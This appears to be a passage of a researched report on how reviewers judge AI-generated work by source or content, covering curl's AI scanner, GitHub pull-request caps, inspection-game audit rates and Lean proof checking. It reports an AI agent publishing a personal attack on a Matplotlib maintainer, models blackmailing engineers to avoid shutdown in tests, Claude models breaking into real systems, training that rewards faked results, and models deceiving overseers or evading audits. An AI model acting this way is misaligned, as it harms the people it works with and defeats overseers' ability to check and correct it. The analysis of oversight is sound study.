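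### Forty-five claims from one source

In late October 2026, a curl maintainer signed the project up for OSS Scanner, an Anthropic service that uses AI to search important open-source software for vulnerabilities. On November 5, Anthropic emailed the project 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) gives the maintainers' verdicts.

| Verdict | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
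| Vulnerability | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

In the completely wrong report, the AI had the problem backwards. Its suggested patch would have created the very vulnerability it described.

Because all the claims came from one known scanner, the maintainers could measure how far to trust it. Of its 45 claims, 41 (91%) identified something that needed fixing, but only 11% identified an actual vulnerability. A single reliability score would hide this difference. A maintainer who gets another batch from the scanner should take the reported bugs seriously but be skeptical that they are vulnerabilities.

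The scanner's 11% is lower than the average for other reports in 2026, but this doesn't show that it is worse at finding vulnerabilities. With only 45 claims, its long-run rate could plausibly be from 5% to 24%, and the maintainers had just tightened their standards. They also classed only about 43% of other reports that year as ordinary bugs, so the scanner may well waste less of their time on problems that don't exist.

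Yet Stenberg is thinking of leaving the program if the findings stay this trivial. Anthropic had rated 44 of the 45 as low severity and one as medium, which the maintainers downgraded to low. No user had ever run into most of the bugs, and two weeks later the team still hadn't fixed 11 of them. A source can be right nine times out of ten and still not be worth much attention if its findings hardly matter, which is the case in the reading rule where g is high but v is low.

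The scanner's record may not apply to its next batch either. Stenberg doesn't think Anthropic says which model the scanner uses, so the maintainers may not know when the model changes. They had tested another Anthropic model earlier in the year. In the result Tsai quotes, they confirmed one of its five claims, classed another as an ordinary bug and rejected the other three.

### Limits on code

Automated tests can check a lot of code before anyone reads it, but a written claim about security is harder to check this way. People usually propose code changes to an open-source project as pull requests, which the maintainers can merge or close. A pull request to curl has to pass about 200 automated jobs before a person looks at it. Stenberg writes in *A human in control* (2026) that AI review tools often find another problem or two in a complicated change even after human reviewers have run out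 of objections.

This has not been enough to keep the load down. In his weekly report for October 24, 2026, Stenberg described a steep rise in AI-assisted pull requests, some with long AI-written explanations from people he suspected didn't understand their own changes. The project now allows each contributor only two open pull requests at a time, whether or not they use AI, so maintainers don't have to guess who used it. The limit prevents one person with an AI agent from filling the queue, but a hundred such people could still fill it.

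GitHub offers similar limits to every project it hosts. Developers merged about 25 million pull requests a month there in January 2023 and more than 90 million by mid-2026, according to GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*. The company has added several controls during 2026:

- In February, it let projects turn off pull requests or accept them only from collaborators, people who already have permission to change the code (GitHub's *New repository settings for configuring pull request access*, 2026).
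- In June, it let them cap how many pull requests each outsider can have open, with a list of trusted people who are exempt (GitHub's *Limit open pull requests for users without write access*, 2026).
- In August, it let organizations set one cap for all their projects (GitHub's *Set pull request limits at the organization level*, 2026).

Pull requests opened by an AI agent count toward its user's limit. But the limit applies to each project separately, so it doesn't stop someone from sending one pull request to each of several hundred projects. GitHub says it is looking for ways to catch this.

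There is little evidence yet on how well the caps work. An AutoGPT maintainer said the cap had made the team want to review pull requests again, and a Homebrew maintainer said it let the project keep accepting outside work at a manageable rate. GitHub chose these quotes for its announcement and published no figures on how the caps affected review times or quality.

GitHub also plans to exempt some people automatically, based on signs such as account age and earlier merged pull requests, according to Visual Studio Magazine's *GitHub Extends Contribution Controls from PRs to Issues* (2026). This would save maintainers from keeping lists by hand, but it would make a fairly neutral limit depend more on who the contributor is.

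### Letting people in by invitation

Mitchell Hashimoto, who created the terminal program Ghostty, took a more direct approach in February 2026 with *Vouch*, a tool that lets a project refuse contributions from anyone a trusted member hasn't approved. A newcomer might introduce themselves in a discussion, and a collaborator can approve them by replying "vouch". The software can automatically close pull requests from people without approval. Collaborators can also "denounce" people to block them, and a less strict setting blocks only those people.

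Hashimoto's reasoning is close to Spence's theory of signals. Writing a code change no longer takes enough effort to keep out people who aren't serious, so he wants existing members to decide whom to trust.

Projects can also share their lists, so that someone approved in one is automatically approved in others. This spares a good contributor from starting again each time, but if four projects copy a listing from a fifth, all five listings may rest on one person's judgment. A mistaken denunciation could spread the same way.

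Hashimoto calls the system experimental and gives no results. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, points out that each project decides for itself whom to approve and why. A project that asks for a short conversation first would treat newcomers very differently from one that approves only its members' friends.

### What newcomers lose

GitHub acknowledged in *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* that restrictions can fall hardest on first-time contributors acting in good faith. Some evidence suggests that newcomers are already doing worse. Afroz, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*, collected more than 1.2 million pull requests from 294 popular projects. They used activity in 2023 and 2024 to predict what 2025 would have looked like if nothing had changed, then compared the prediction with what happened.

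| Contributors | Pull requests per week, compared with prediction | Share merged, compared with prediction |
|---|---|---|
| One-time | 25 more (+6%) | 18% lower |
| Recurring | 497 more (+7%) | 3% lower |

The share of one-time contributors' pull requests that were merged fell from about half to about 40%. But these contributors sent only about one in 20 of the extra pull requests, so projects that shut them out would avoid little of the increase. The recurring group, though, includes anyone who contributed to a project more than once, even a newcomer who sent three AI-written changes in a week.

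The study compares pull requests across years without identifying which ones AI wrote. The lower merge rate could mean that newcomers' code got worse, that tired maintainers became stricter with strangers, or both. The study also can't rule out other changes in 2025, because it had no comparison group of projects unaffected by AI.

A project that turns away casual contributors may later struggle to replace maintainers who leave, because maintainers usually start out as users who send in a small fix. It could lose all of the casual contributors' work and hardly notice for a year. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research on popular GitHub projects in which casual contributors were 49% of all contributors but made less than 2% of the changes.

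*Open Source Stewardship Communities* (2026) describes maintainers who use AI heavily themselves but refuse all outside code, whether a person or an AI wrote it. They still want bug reports and ideas from users, but have their own agents write the changes. This removes the work of reviewing strangers' code, but it is unclear where the next maintainers will come from.

A milder rule is to give each newcomer one chance. ezyang proposes this in *OSS code review, in the era of LLMs*, drawing on years of helping outsiders get changes into PyTorch, a machine-learning library. He would take over a basically good change and let an AI agent finish it. He would close any other change with a short explanation, and the contributor would have to do something more demanding to earn another look. He admits that this is hard on beginners, but points out that they can now ask an AI agent endless questions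 about an unfamiliar project.

Most reviewers don't seem to want to exclude AI-written code. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 people with experience of code review in 31 countries and found that AI authorship alone was not a reason to reject a pull request. Reviewers wanted to know that someone had tested the change, could explain it and would maintain it. They judged newcomers more by their participation in the review than by their profiles. If that is right, the account age that GitHub plans to use is a poor proxy for what reviewers care about.

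Afroz and colleagues found a similar preference when they asked 229 open-source practitioners which measures they would be likely to adopt. Stricter automated tests were the most popular, at 73%, while only 39% were likely to require a verified identity or a member's endorsement, as Vouch does. But both surveys record only what people say. A reviewer who believes in judging each change on its merits may still close a stranger's pull request when tired.

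Beginners may also get blunter reviews and less teaching when their code does get read. Over a quarter of the people who gave Rahman and colleagues a substantive answer about communication said they had become more direct or did less teaching when reviewing AI-written code. One explained that human authors need empathy and reasons to learn, but that AI reviews are "purely transactional". A beginner who learned a lot while using AI could still get this kind of review.

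### An AI agent against Matplotlib

In February 2026, a dispute arose at Matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts, over a task meant to teach newcomers. An AI agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a small change to make the library faster, in response to an issue the maintainers had marked as a good first task. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the pull request because an AI agent had sent it. The agent then published a blog post attacking him by name and linked to it from the discussion, adding, "Judge the code, not the coder," Willison reports.

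In *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), the agent argued that open source is supposed to be about "code quality, not contributor identity", and that projects should welcome faster code from anyone. The principle has some merit, whatever one thinks of the attack, because users benefit from a faster library no matter who improved it, and anyone can measure the speed.

In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh gives two reasons for closing the AI agent's request. Matplotlib requires a person to be involved in new code, to protect its volunteers' time. He had also reserved the task for a beginner to learn how to contribute. He spent longer finding the improvement, testing it and writing it up than making the change himself would have taken. He considered that effort wasted on an agent because it was only worthwhile if a person learned from it.

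His second reason differs from the usual case for sorting by source. A maintainer who reviews a new account's code last is using the account as evidence of the code's quality. Shambaugh didn't need to believe that the agent's code was bad, because even perfect code would have defeated the purpose of the task. The agent's slogan is therefore not a valid objection to this reason, just as a fast time doesn't entitle a professional to win a beginners' race.

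The maintainers later decided that the speed gain was too fragile and varied too much between machines to justify merging the code, whoever wrote it. A commenter on Shambaugh's blog thought this undermined his case, since a human beginner would have wasted their time too, and the maintainers could have avoided the drama by rejecting the code on its merits. Another replied that a beginner would at least have learned from the feedback. The first commenter has a point, since the task turned out to be a poor choice for beginners. But the maintainers only learned this through further discussion, and their policy exists partly so that they don't have to examine every agent's code that closely.

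The teaching argument covers only tasks that a project sets aside for learners. For other changes, the case against agents rests on review time and on having someone to answer for the code, and it weakens if the agents' code proves reliable. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compares pull requests from agents and people that the same maintainers reviewed. Someone other than the author approved 35% of the agents' requests and 53% of the people's. About 95% of the approved requests in each group were merged, so the gap arises at approval. These figures can't show whether reviewers were responding to the code or to who sent it.

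About a quarter of the online comments Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had linked directly to its post. He attributed this to how persuasive the post was and how much work it would take to check every claim. The news site Ars Technica then covered the story using quotes attributed to him that an AI had made up.

The agent later apologized, according to Particle.news' *Matplotlib Maintainers Rebuff AI Agent, Lock Discussion After Bot's Public Attack*, though it isn't clear whether the agent or a person wrote the apology. The person running the agent eventually came forward anonymously and described it as a social experiment, according to a copy of Shambaugh's follow-up on Longterm Wiki. They didn't explain why they had left it running for six days after the attack, when Shambaugh had nobody to talk to about it. Matplotlib's rule gives the maintainers a person to talk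 to when something goes wrong, though it can't guarantee good code.

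## What changes when the AI system adapts to the filter?

The curl project's bans on people who sent AI-written junk failed because they depended on an account name, which people could easily change. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) analyzes how to sort people who can change the features that the sorting rule uses. Its first example is the finding that children do better at school if their parents own many books. A school could use this to choose its students, but only until parents heard about the rule and bought many books without reading them.

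Hardt and colleagues describe the problem as a game between two players. Jury, the reviewer, publishes a rule for accepting and rejecting. Contestant, the producer, sees the rule and can change his features before Jury applies it. He does this only if he gains more from acceptance than he loses by making the change. Jury wants to sort producers by their original features.

Suppose a software project scores contributors from 0 to 100, and those with 50 or more do good work. Acceptance is worth 20 hours of a contributor's time, and each extra point takes an hour to fake. If the project accepts everyone with at least 50, anyone with a true score of 31 to 49 will fake the rest, and the project will let in people it meant to refuse. If it raises the bar to 69, someone with a true score of 50 will spend the 19 hours needed to reach it, but someone with 49 would need 20 hours and won't bother. The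 project sorts everyone correctly again, although some good contributors waste up to 19 hours each.

In Spence's theory, good applicants stand out because they can acquire each unit of the signal more easily. Here everyone needs the same amount of time to gain a point, but good contributors start closer to the bar. Both methods fail when faking becomes easy enough. If an AI tool cuts the time to six minutes a point, the project would need a bar of 249, but the scale ends at 100, which even a contributor who starts at zero can reach in ten hours.

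Hardt and colleagues prove that a reviewer can efficiently learn a nearly optimal rule if each set of features takes a fixed amount of effort to acquire, much as a shelf of books has a fixed price. Without that condition, finding such a rule can be too hard for any practical algorithm. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that even a locally optimal rule can be hard to find.

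A classifier that ignores adaptation can become much less accurate. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) reproduces Hardt and colleagues' experimental setting with a classifier that is right 81% of the time when nobody adapts, but only about 54% of the time once the people it classifies can change their features. Guessing would score 50%. Methods that allow for adaptation do much better, but they need a reasonable estimate of how hard it is to fake features. Hardt and colleagues beat a standard classifier on spam from a Brazilian social network using a rough estimate. However, AI keeps making faking easier, so even a rough estimate may soon be out of date.

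### Features that are expensive to fake

A reviewer who expects producers to adapt should prefer features that a bad producer would find hard to change, even if those features predict quality less well today.

| Feature | What a bad producer needs to fake it |
|---|---|
| Writing style | a prompt |
| A self-declared label | a false statement |
| A long record | months of acceptable work |
| A verified identity | somebody else's identity |
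| A passed test | usually, work that really passes |

Verified identity would have made curl's bans harder to escape, because a banned person couldn't easily return under another name. But it is little help in judging whether a newcomer's first report is any good. A long record is better evidence, but it now takes less effort to build because AI can do much of the work.

Tests can lead producers to improve their work, an advantage that the model leaves out. Hardt and colleagues treat every change a producer makes as gaming, which would make studying for an exam a form of cheating. If a programmer fixes a bug because the project's tests would otherwise fail, the code is better and the project should accept it. Tests have this advantage only to the extent that they cover what matters.

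The best features to filter on may be those that a bad producer can't change without giving up what he wants. Hardt and colleagues give the example of a spam message with a link to malicious software. The spammer can reword the message, but without the link it has no purpose. Checking for the link is already a kind of content review, so the more producers adapt, the less work a reviewer can save by checking only surface features.

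A reviewer might instead keep the rule secret. Hardt and colleagues call this a fragile solution because rules leak, and outsiders can often work them out from what gets accepted. Secrecy also prevents honest producers from correcting mistakes, such as a wrong AI label on a draft. Hardt and colleagues accept that some reviewers may still find secrecy necessary.

### How often to check a trusted source

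Even a feature that is hard to acquire, such as a verified name or a long record, only gets a producer past the filter. A reviewer still has to worry about what the producer does next. Game theorists study this problem with inspection games, which they first developed in the 1960s for arms control.

Suppose a producer gains g from misconduct that nobody detects and loses f if someone catches it. Reviewers audit a share a of outputs, and an audit always finds any misconduct. On average, misconduct then brings the producer

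(1 − a) × g − a × f

This is negative, and honesty pays better, only if

a > g / (g + f)

If the gain g is 1 and the penalty f is 9, reviewers have to audit more than 10% of outputs to deter misconduct. If they audit none of a trusted class's outputs, a is zero and any gain makes misconduct worthwhile, however large the penalty, because nobody will ever impose it.

Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, derives the same threshold for a country that has signed an arms-control treaty, and also covers inspections that miss violations. If an audit catches only a share d of misconduct, a × d must exceed the threshold. In the example, reviewers who catch 80% need to audit 12.5% of outputs, and those who catch half need to audit 20%. If they catch less than 10%, the AI system still does better by misbehaving, even if they audit every output.

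The overseer who read ten of source A's 900 daily outputs was auditing 1.1% of them and catching 80% of the faults in those she read. That would deter deliberate misconduct only if the penalty were more than 110 times the gain. This calculation treats each act separately, so it understates the deterrent for repeat offenders. A producer who misbehaved in 100 outputs would have a 59% chance of being caught at least once. An overseer with few audits can therefore deter a steady stream of small abuses more easily than a single serious one.

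Ticket inspections in Munich show why it is hard to tell whether an audit rate is right. In 1997 the city treasurer complained that fines covered only about half the cost of the inspectors. Avenhaus points out that if inspectors checked every passenger, everyone would buy a ticket and there would be no fines. An overseer whose audits find nothing has the same difficulty, because the audits could be working perfectly or missing everything. Planting known faults, as described earlier, would help her tell which.

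If a reviewer stops auditing because she finds nothing, misconduct becomes worthwhile again. In Avenhaus's model of ticket inspection on trains, the stable outcome is that inspectors check some of the time and some passengers travel without a ticket. The share of passengers without a ticket equals the cost of a check divided by the fine, so more passengers cheat when checks are more expensive.

An inspector can do better by committing to a policy in advance. Avenhaus and Zamir (1995) call this leadership in *Inspection Games*. If she announces that she will audit 11% of outputs whatever she finds, and producers believe her, their best option is to behave well. She can safely publish the rate as long as she picks the outputs at random.

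People don't respond as precisely as the formula suggests. In an experiment by Cason and Gangadharan (2006), firms were in either a group inspected often or a group inspected rarely, and a firm in the first group that passed an inspection had some chance of moving to the rarely inspected group. Violations rose when following the rules cost more and when good behavior was less likely to earn a move. But they rose gradually, whereas the theory predicts a jump from no violations to constant ones at the threshold. An overseer should therefore treat 10% as a rough guide and expect little difference between audit rates of 9% and 11%.

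### What the unwatched group does

Reviewers who concentrate on a suspect group have less time to watch everyone else. Harcourt's *Against Prediction* (2007) argues that this focus can increase total wrongdoing, even when the suspect group does offend more often.

*Muslim Profiles Post 9/11* (Harcourt, 2006), a paper on counterterrorism, makes this argument using tax audits as one example. In the mid-1990s the US tax authority singled out drywall contractors and car dealers for audits. These groups presumably cheated less as a result, but accountants and bankers might have felt safer and cheated more. Total cheating depends on which group responds more strongly. In a hypothetical case Harcourt gives, profiling equalizes two groups' offending rates but raises the average from 1.15 to 1.3 offenses per 100 million people, because the profiled group hardly reacts.

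For an example closer to AI outputs, suppose 900 trusted contributors and 100 suspect ones each send one change a day, and reviewers can audit 100. For simplicity, assume an audit always finds misconduct and stops the change. Reviewers first choose changes at random, then switch to auditing every suspect and nobody else. The suspects' misconduct rate falls from 10% to 8%, while the rate among trusted contributors, who now know that nobody checks them, rises from 1% to 2%.

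| | Random audits | Audit only suspects |
|---|---|---|
| Misconduct by suspects | 10 | 8 |
| Misconduct by trusted contributors | 9 | 18 |
| Caught | 1.9 | 8 |
| Gets through | 17.1 | 18 |

There is more misconduct than before, and slightly more of it gets through, but the reviewers would probably think the new policy a great success because they catch four times as much. *Harcourt contra divinationem*, Shalizi's review of Harcourt's book, makes the same point about the police, whose job is to reduce crime rather than to carry out successful searches.

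Small changes in the numbers reverse the result. If the trusted contributors' misconduct rate rises only to 1.5%, 13.5 cases get through and the new policy is better. The policy makes things worse only if their rate rises above 1.9%, nearly double what it was. Nobody knows how strongly people in such groups respond, and Harcourt found no empirical studies that measured this response for racial profiling. Moskos, who reviewed Harcourt's book for a sociology journal, found the argument more intriguing as theory than as practice.

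*Looking at Prediction from an Economics Perspective* (2008) replies to Harcourt that profiling is always efficient if those who use it do so properly. This must be true in the sense that someone who knew exactly how each group would respond could do at least as well as dividing the audits equally, since an equal division is one of the options. But the best division might mean auditing the less suspicious group more, because it responds more to audits. Harcourt's warning still applies to reviewers who only know which group has more faults, because they can't work out the best division from that.

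Random audits can at least measure the groups fairly. *Against Prediction* notes that selective searches change the behavior they are supposed to measure, so only random searches allow a fair comparison between groups' offending rates. Auditing trusted contributors at random would also keep their chance of getting caught above zero.

Producers may also switch to a different kind of misconduct. The metal detectors installed at US airports in 1973 sharply reduced hijackings, but Harcourt cites research that found a proportionally larger increase in other attacks, such as bombings and hostage-taking. A project that protects one channel should therefore watch for misconduct in the others before concluding that the protection worked.

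### Can an AI model be deterred?

The inspection game assumes that the producer has something to lose. The person who sends AI-written reports can lose an account or a reputation, and the company that sells the model can lose customers. It is much less clear what the model itself can lose, because when a project closes one account, the same model keeps running unchanged in thousands of others.

*Against Prediction* describes the case where a group's offending rate stays the same however much the police watch it. If an AI model is like this, audits can catch its faults but can't discourage them. But an overseer who concentrates on source B needn't worry that A's model will produce more faults because it's audited less. Harcourt's objection then applies only to the people who use and build the models.

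Some models might behave better when they expect someone to check their work, perhaps because they have learned that poor conduct leads to retraining. That would be a kind of deterrence, but an overseer shouldn't rely on it without evidence that the particular model behaves this way.

Developers can act more directly by changing the model. AI models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional test scenarios, for example by blackmailing engineers to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic dealt with this problem, which had also appeared in its Claude 4 models. The company changed how it trained its models rather than relying on the threat of a penalty.

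The formula from the inspection game still matters during training, even if the model doesn't fear getting caught or know that it might be. Developers often let a model attempt many tasks, score the results and adjust the model so that whatever scored well becomes more common. Suppose a faked result scores one point more than an honest one if the graders miss it and nine points less if they catch it. If they catch fewer than one in ten fakes, faking raises the average score, so training makes it more common.

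Outside reviewers can't adjust the model, but they can put pressure on its developer. If a project refuses all of source A's outputs after a bad audit, the developer has a reason to find and fix the cause. This works slowly, because the developer may need to train a new version. It also works only if the developer cares about losing that project, and a company with millions of users might not notice the loss.

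### Why a model's record counts for less

Goldman thought track records might be the best evidence a novice could have about an expert. An AI model's track record is still useful, but it supports weaker conclusions than the same record would for a person.

Good behavior on small tasks may not carry over to important ones. Suppose the penalty for misconduct is 9 and reviewers catch 20% of it. When misconduct would gain only 1, a catch rate above 10% is enough to deter a purely selfish producer, so it behaves well. When misconduct would gain 81, deterrence requires a catch rate above 90%, so the same producer misbehaves. Reviewers can't distinguish this producer from an honest one by its behavior on small tasks, however many it completes.

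The same gap exists even if the model isn't calculating anything. If it completes 1,000 routine tasks without a fault, an overseer can be 95% confident that its fault rate on independent tasks like those is below about 0.3%. But she has learned little about tasks that are both rare and dangerous, since the sample may not include any. She can't safely test the model on real ones, so she has to use simulations, where it may behave differently. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) says that testing whether a model will misbehave when it has the chance is a much harder scientific problem than testing what it can do.

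A record can also look clean because nobody searched in the right place. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found these incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. According to its paper *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the scan missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident, from January.

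Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The wider search makes the record much more convincing, but because the reviewer was a Claude model, it might share some of the blind spots of the models it was checking.

Copies of a model are likely to make the same mistakes at the same time. If 100 programmers each have a 1% chance of making a certain error, and they work independently, the chance that ten or more make it is less than one in ten million. If 100 copies of one model always behave alike, there is a 1% chance that all of them make the error. The average is one error in both cases, but a team can more easily recover from one bad change than from 100.

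Shared mistakes also make a long record less informative. If n outputs have faults that are correlated, with a correlation of r between any two of them, they are worth roughly as much as this many independent outputs:

n / [1 + (n − 1) × r]

If the correlation between outputs is 0.1, 1,000 of them provide about as much evidence as ten independent outputs. Ten clean outputs aren't enough to rule out a fault rate of 25%. Nobody seems to have a good general figure for the correlation, and it probably varies a lot between tasks, but an overseer shouldn't treat a thousand similar outputs from one model as a thousand separate tests.

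A new version may also be less reliable than the old one. Kutasov and colleagues' work shows that a bad record can go out of date too, because developers retrain their models to remove faults. The developer's record may stay useful for longer. If a company's last ten updates caused no trouble, that is some evidence that it tests updates well, even though the eleventh model is new.

This problem is more serious when each generation of AI helps to approve the next. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) examines a plan to let AI agents do more and more alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. Researchers would first check that the agents weren't secretly pursuing goals of their own. The agents would then help build the safety case for the next generation, and eventually take over most of the research. If five safety cases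 in a row each had an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all five were right would be about 77%.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that the plan could go badly wrong even if no agent sabotages anything. Much of the research consists of "fuzzy tasks", which have no clear standard of success and which people misjudge in systematic ways. They expect the agents' work to contain undetected systematic errors, which could together produce a convincing but false assurance that a dangerous model is safe. This is a prediction rather than an experimental result, but it is a reason to be careful with a record that consists mostly of human reviewers' approval.

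### Judging research by how it was made

Reviewers who can't judge a piece of research directly may still be able to judge how it was produced. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Joe Carlsmith, 2025) distinguishes output-focused evaluation, which examines the work itself, from process-focused evaluation, which examines what produced it. To check whether a string theory textbook is accurate, a reader can try to follow the physics, or can look at the peer review process and the reputations of the professors who wrote it. In this report's terms, the first is content review and the second relies on provenance.

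Carlsmith argues that most real judgments depend on both the content of an output and its source. For example, a detective might believe Bob's alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because Bob probably couldn't invent such a good story. A superintelligent Bob could invent one, so the same alibi would be much weaker evidence. How much a reviewer can trust an output therefore depends on what its author could fake.

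How much a reviewer learns from finding no bugs also depends on what the code's author is trying to do. Carlsmith gives the example of a manager who reviews an employee's code carefully enough to find honest mistakes but not bugs hidden on purpose. Suppose 10% of the employee's changes contain an accidental bug and 5% contain a hidden one, and the manager catches 80% of the accidental bugs but only 10% of the hidden ones. If she finds nothing in a change, the chance that it contains an accidental bug is about 2%, and the chance that it contains a hidden one is about 4.5%. A hidden bug is now about twice as likely as an accidental one, though it was half as likely before the review. Learning whether the employee can be trusted may then help her more than reading the code again.

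The case for using provenance therefore gets stronger when producers can fool content review. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) showed in a deliberate stress test that harmful training data written by an AI model can pass an automated screen. If source B learned to produce faults that a reader caught 50% of the time instead of 90%, the chance that a sound-looking report was faulty would rise from 6% to 25%, and B's reputation would matter much more to her.

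To judge an output by its source, a reviewer needs to know who gave the instructions and what they asked for, as well as which model produced it. The same model can write good code for one person and harmful code for another, so the source is still partly unknown when a trusted model works for an unknown user.

Carlsmith thinks process will matter more for some kinds of research than for others. Some work can be judged by a number, such as a model's error rate. Ordinary science relies on experiments and mathematics that people know how to check, and he puts much of alignment research in this group. But some alignment research is closer to philosophy, where reviewers can do little except think hard about whether an argument is right. People already disagree about which human research of this kind is good, so they will have more trouble judging it from an AI system.

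To judge the process, researchers can test how a model's behavior carries over from work they can check to work they can't. For example, if they can grade physics problems at difficulty levels one and two but not three, they can train a model on level one and test it on level two. Good results would be some evidence that the model would also do well on level three. Researchers can also look for signs of deception in the model's internal workings. *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, an earlier forum post, recommends building AI systems whose steps people can supervise, partly so that the systems don't learn to game a measure of the final result.

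Carlsmith warns that a model deliberately deceiving its developers could spoil the first kind of test by behaving well at the levels they can check. A model that understood its own internal workings well enough might be able to mislead them about those workings too. Human colleagues can also deceive, but reviewers usually have better evidence that a colleague is honestly trying to do good research.

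People trust a journal's peer review because much of what it approved later held up, and they would trust an AI research system for a similar reason. Random audits could provide evidence of whether the system's outputs hold up.

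## What can reduce the need to judge by source?

Reviewers judge outputs by source mainly because checking the content takes too long. They would need to do this less if checking were faster or if fewer outputs arrived. The table compares four ways to achieve this.

| Remedy | What it requires | Who bears the burden | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checkers | a precise formal statement | whoever submits the proof | the statement doesn't mean what readers think |
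| Integrity checks, such as looking up references | simple software | authors, who must supply code and data | bad work passes |
| AI reviewers | a small fee per paper | authors of unusual work | copies of a model share mistakes |
| Flow limits | verified identities | prolific people, and those short of money or time | new submitters arrive, or submissions get longer |

### Checking a proof without reading it

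On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant made in 1979. It concerns two similar calculations on a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. If the rows of the table are a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Computers can calculate the determinant of a large table quickly. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains that the AI models proved there is no comparable shortcut for the permanent. The number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate it grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size.

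Both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks proofs. Anthropic's 70-page paper comes with about 73,000 lines of Lean code, according to *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026). OpenAI's version has 440,000 lines, according to the Chinese news report *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (凤凰网, 2026).

The mathematician Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that software checks every step of a formal proof down to the basic rules of logic. If a step doesn't follow, Lean rejects the proof, so nobody has to read every line to know that the reasoning holds. The complexity theorist Aaronson (2026) writes in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that this certifies the VP ≠ VNP proofs to a standard well beyond what journals normally demand.

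Lean applies the same test to a proof whoever wrote it, so the Lean project's public leaderboard can accept solutions from anyone. People review each problem's statement before adding it to the list, and software then checks every solution. Reviewers have only one statement to read per problem, however many solutions arrive, and no reason to consider who sent them.

### What a person still has to read

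Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the theorem written in the file, but not that this theorem is the one the author meant. For example, the formal version of VP ≠ VNP has to define what counts as a method of calculation. If that definition allowed only addition, the theorem would be true but trivial, and Lean would accept the proof.

Sonny's *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not* uses seven tiny files, all of which build successfully, to demonstrate the problem. Five appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5, and another calls 1 a prime number. Automated checks catch the files that rely on an extra assumption. But three files rely on misleading definitions and pass every automated check, including one by a separate program. Only a person who reads the statement and its definitions will notice the error.

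Reading the statement of a mathematical result takes much less time than reading its proof. For one release of mathematical results, a checker has twelve statements to read instead of 249 pages, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*.

In the earlier example, 10% of source A's reports and 40% of source B's were faulty. Suppose the reports are proofs, and that 2% of A's and 5% of B's have sound reasoning but a misleading statement. The other faults are errors in the reasoning, which Lean catches. Of every 100 proofs from B, Lean rejects 35 and accepts 65, 5 of which (about 8%) have a misleading statement. A person who reads the statements catches 90% of the misleading ones.

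| What has been checked | Remaining chance of a fault, source A | Remaining chance of a fault, source B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 40% |
| The reasoning, by Lean | 2% | 8% |
| The statement too, by a person | 0.2% | 0.8% |

B's proofs are still about four times as likely to be faulty as A's, but the gap has shrunk from 30 percentage points to less than one, so for most purposes the reviewer can now ignore a proof's source.

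Misleading statements have already occurred. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their models had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long certain problems take to solve. OpenAI's Lean proof covers a weaker theorem than the one the company announced, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that the company's published work on the equations of fluid flow was also narrower than its announcement. Neither gap is a flaw in the reasoning that Lean checked, but someone who heard only the announcement and "checked in Lean" would be wrong about what OpenAI had formally proved.

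Novaknown adds that, for Anthropic's refutation, AI models compared the Lean theorem with the printed one, and other copies of the same models reviewed the Lean code. Copies of the same model may well misread a definition in the same way, so an institution with only an hour of a mathematician's time should probably use it to compare the two theorems.

In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman says he believes results that Lean has verified, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority" because he hasn't worked through the proofs himself. He has a point, since he is trusting Lean instead of an author, but Lean is much easier to test than an author. Anyone can rerun it on the same file, or use a different checker in case Lean has a bug. Lean has had at least one bug that affected its soundness, according to Xena's *…and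 the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean for mathematicians. The post recommends several tests before anyone relies on AI-written Lean code, and notes that in many cases nobody has done them systematically.

### Correct but not worth reading

A proof checker helps an overseer who wants to keep false theorems out of use more than it helps an editor who wants to find interesting papers. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Three of the papers without Lean code have since been retracted because of a sign error, Xena reports. If all 722 had come with complete Lean proofs, the overseer would have little left to do besides read the statements. The editor would still have almost as much work picking the ten most interesting papers, because Lean doesn't check whether a theorem is important. OpenAI's models took three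 hours on average to produce each result, Proofs and Prompts says, so the next release could easily be larger.

Lean also can't check most outputs, because nobody can write a formal statement of what makes a history paper or a safety report good. Tests like the 200 automated jobs at curl do a similar check on code, but they catch only the faults someone thought to test for.

### Integrity checks and quality filters

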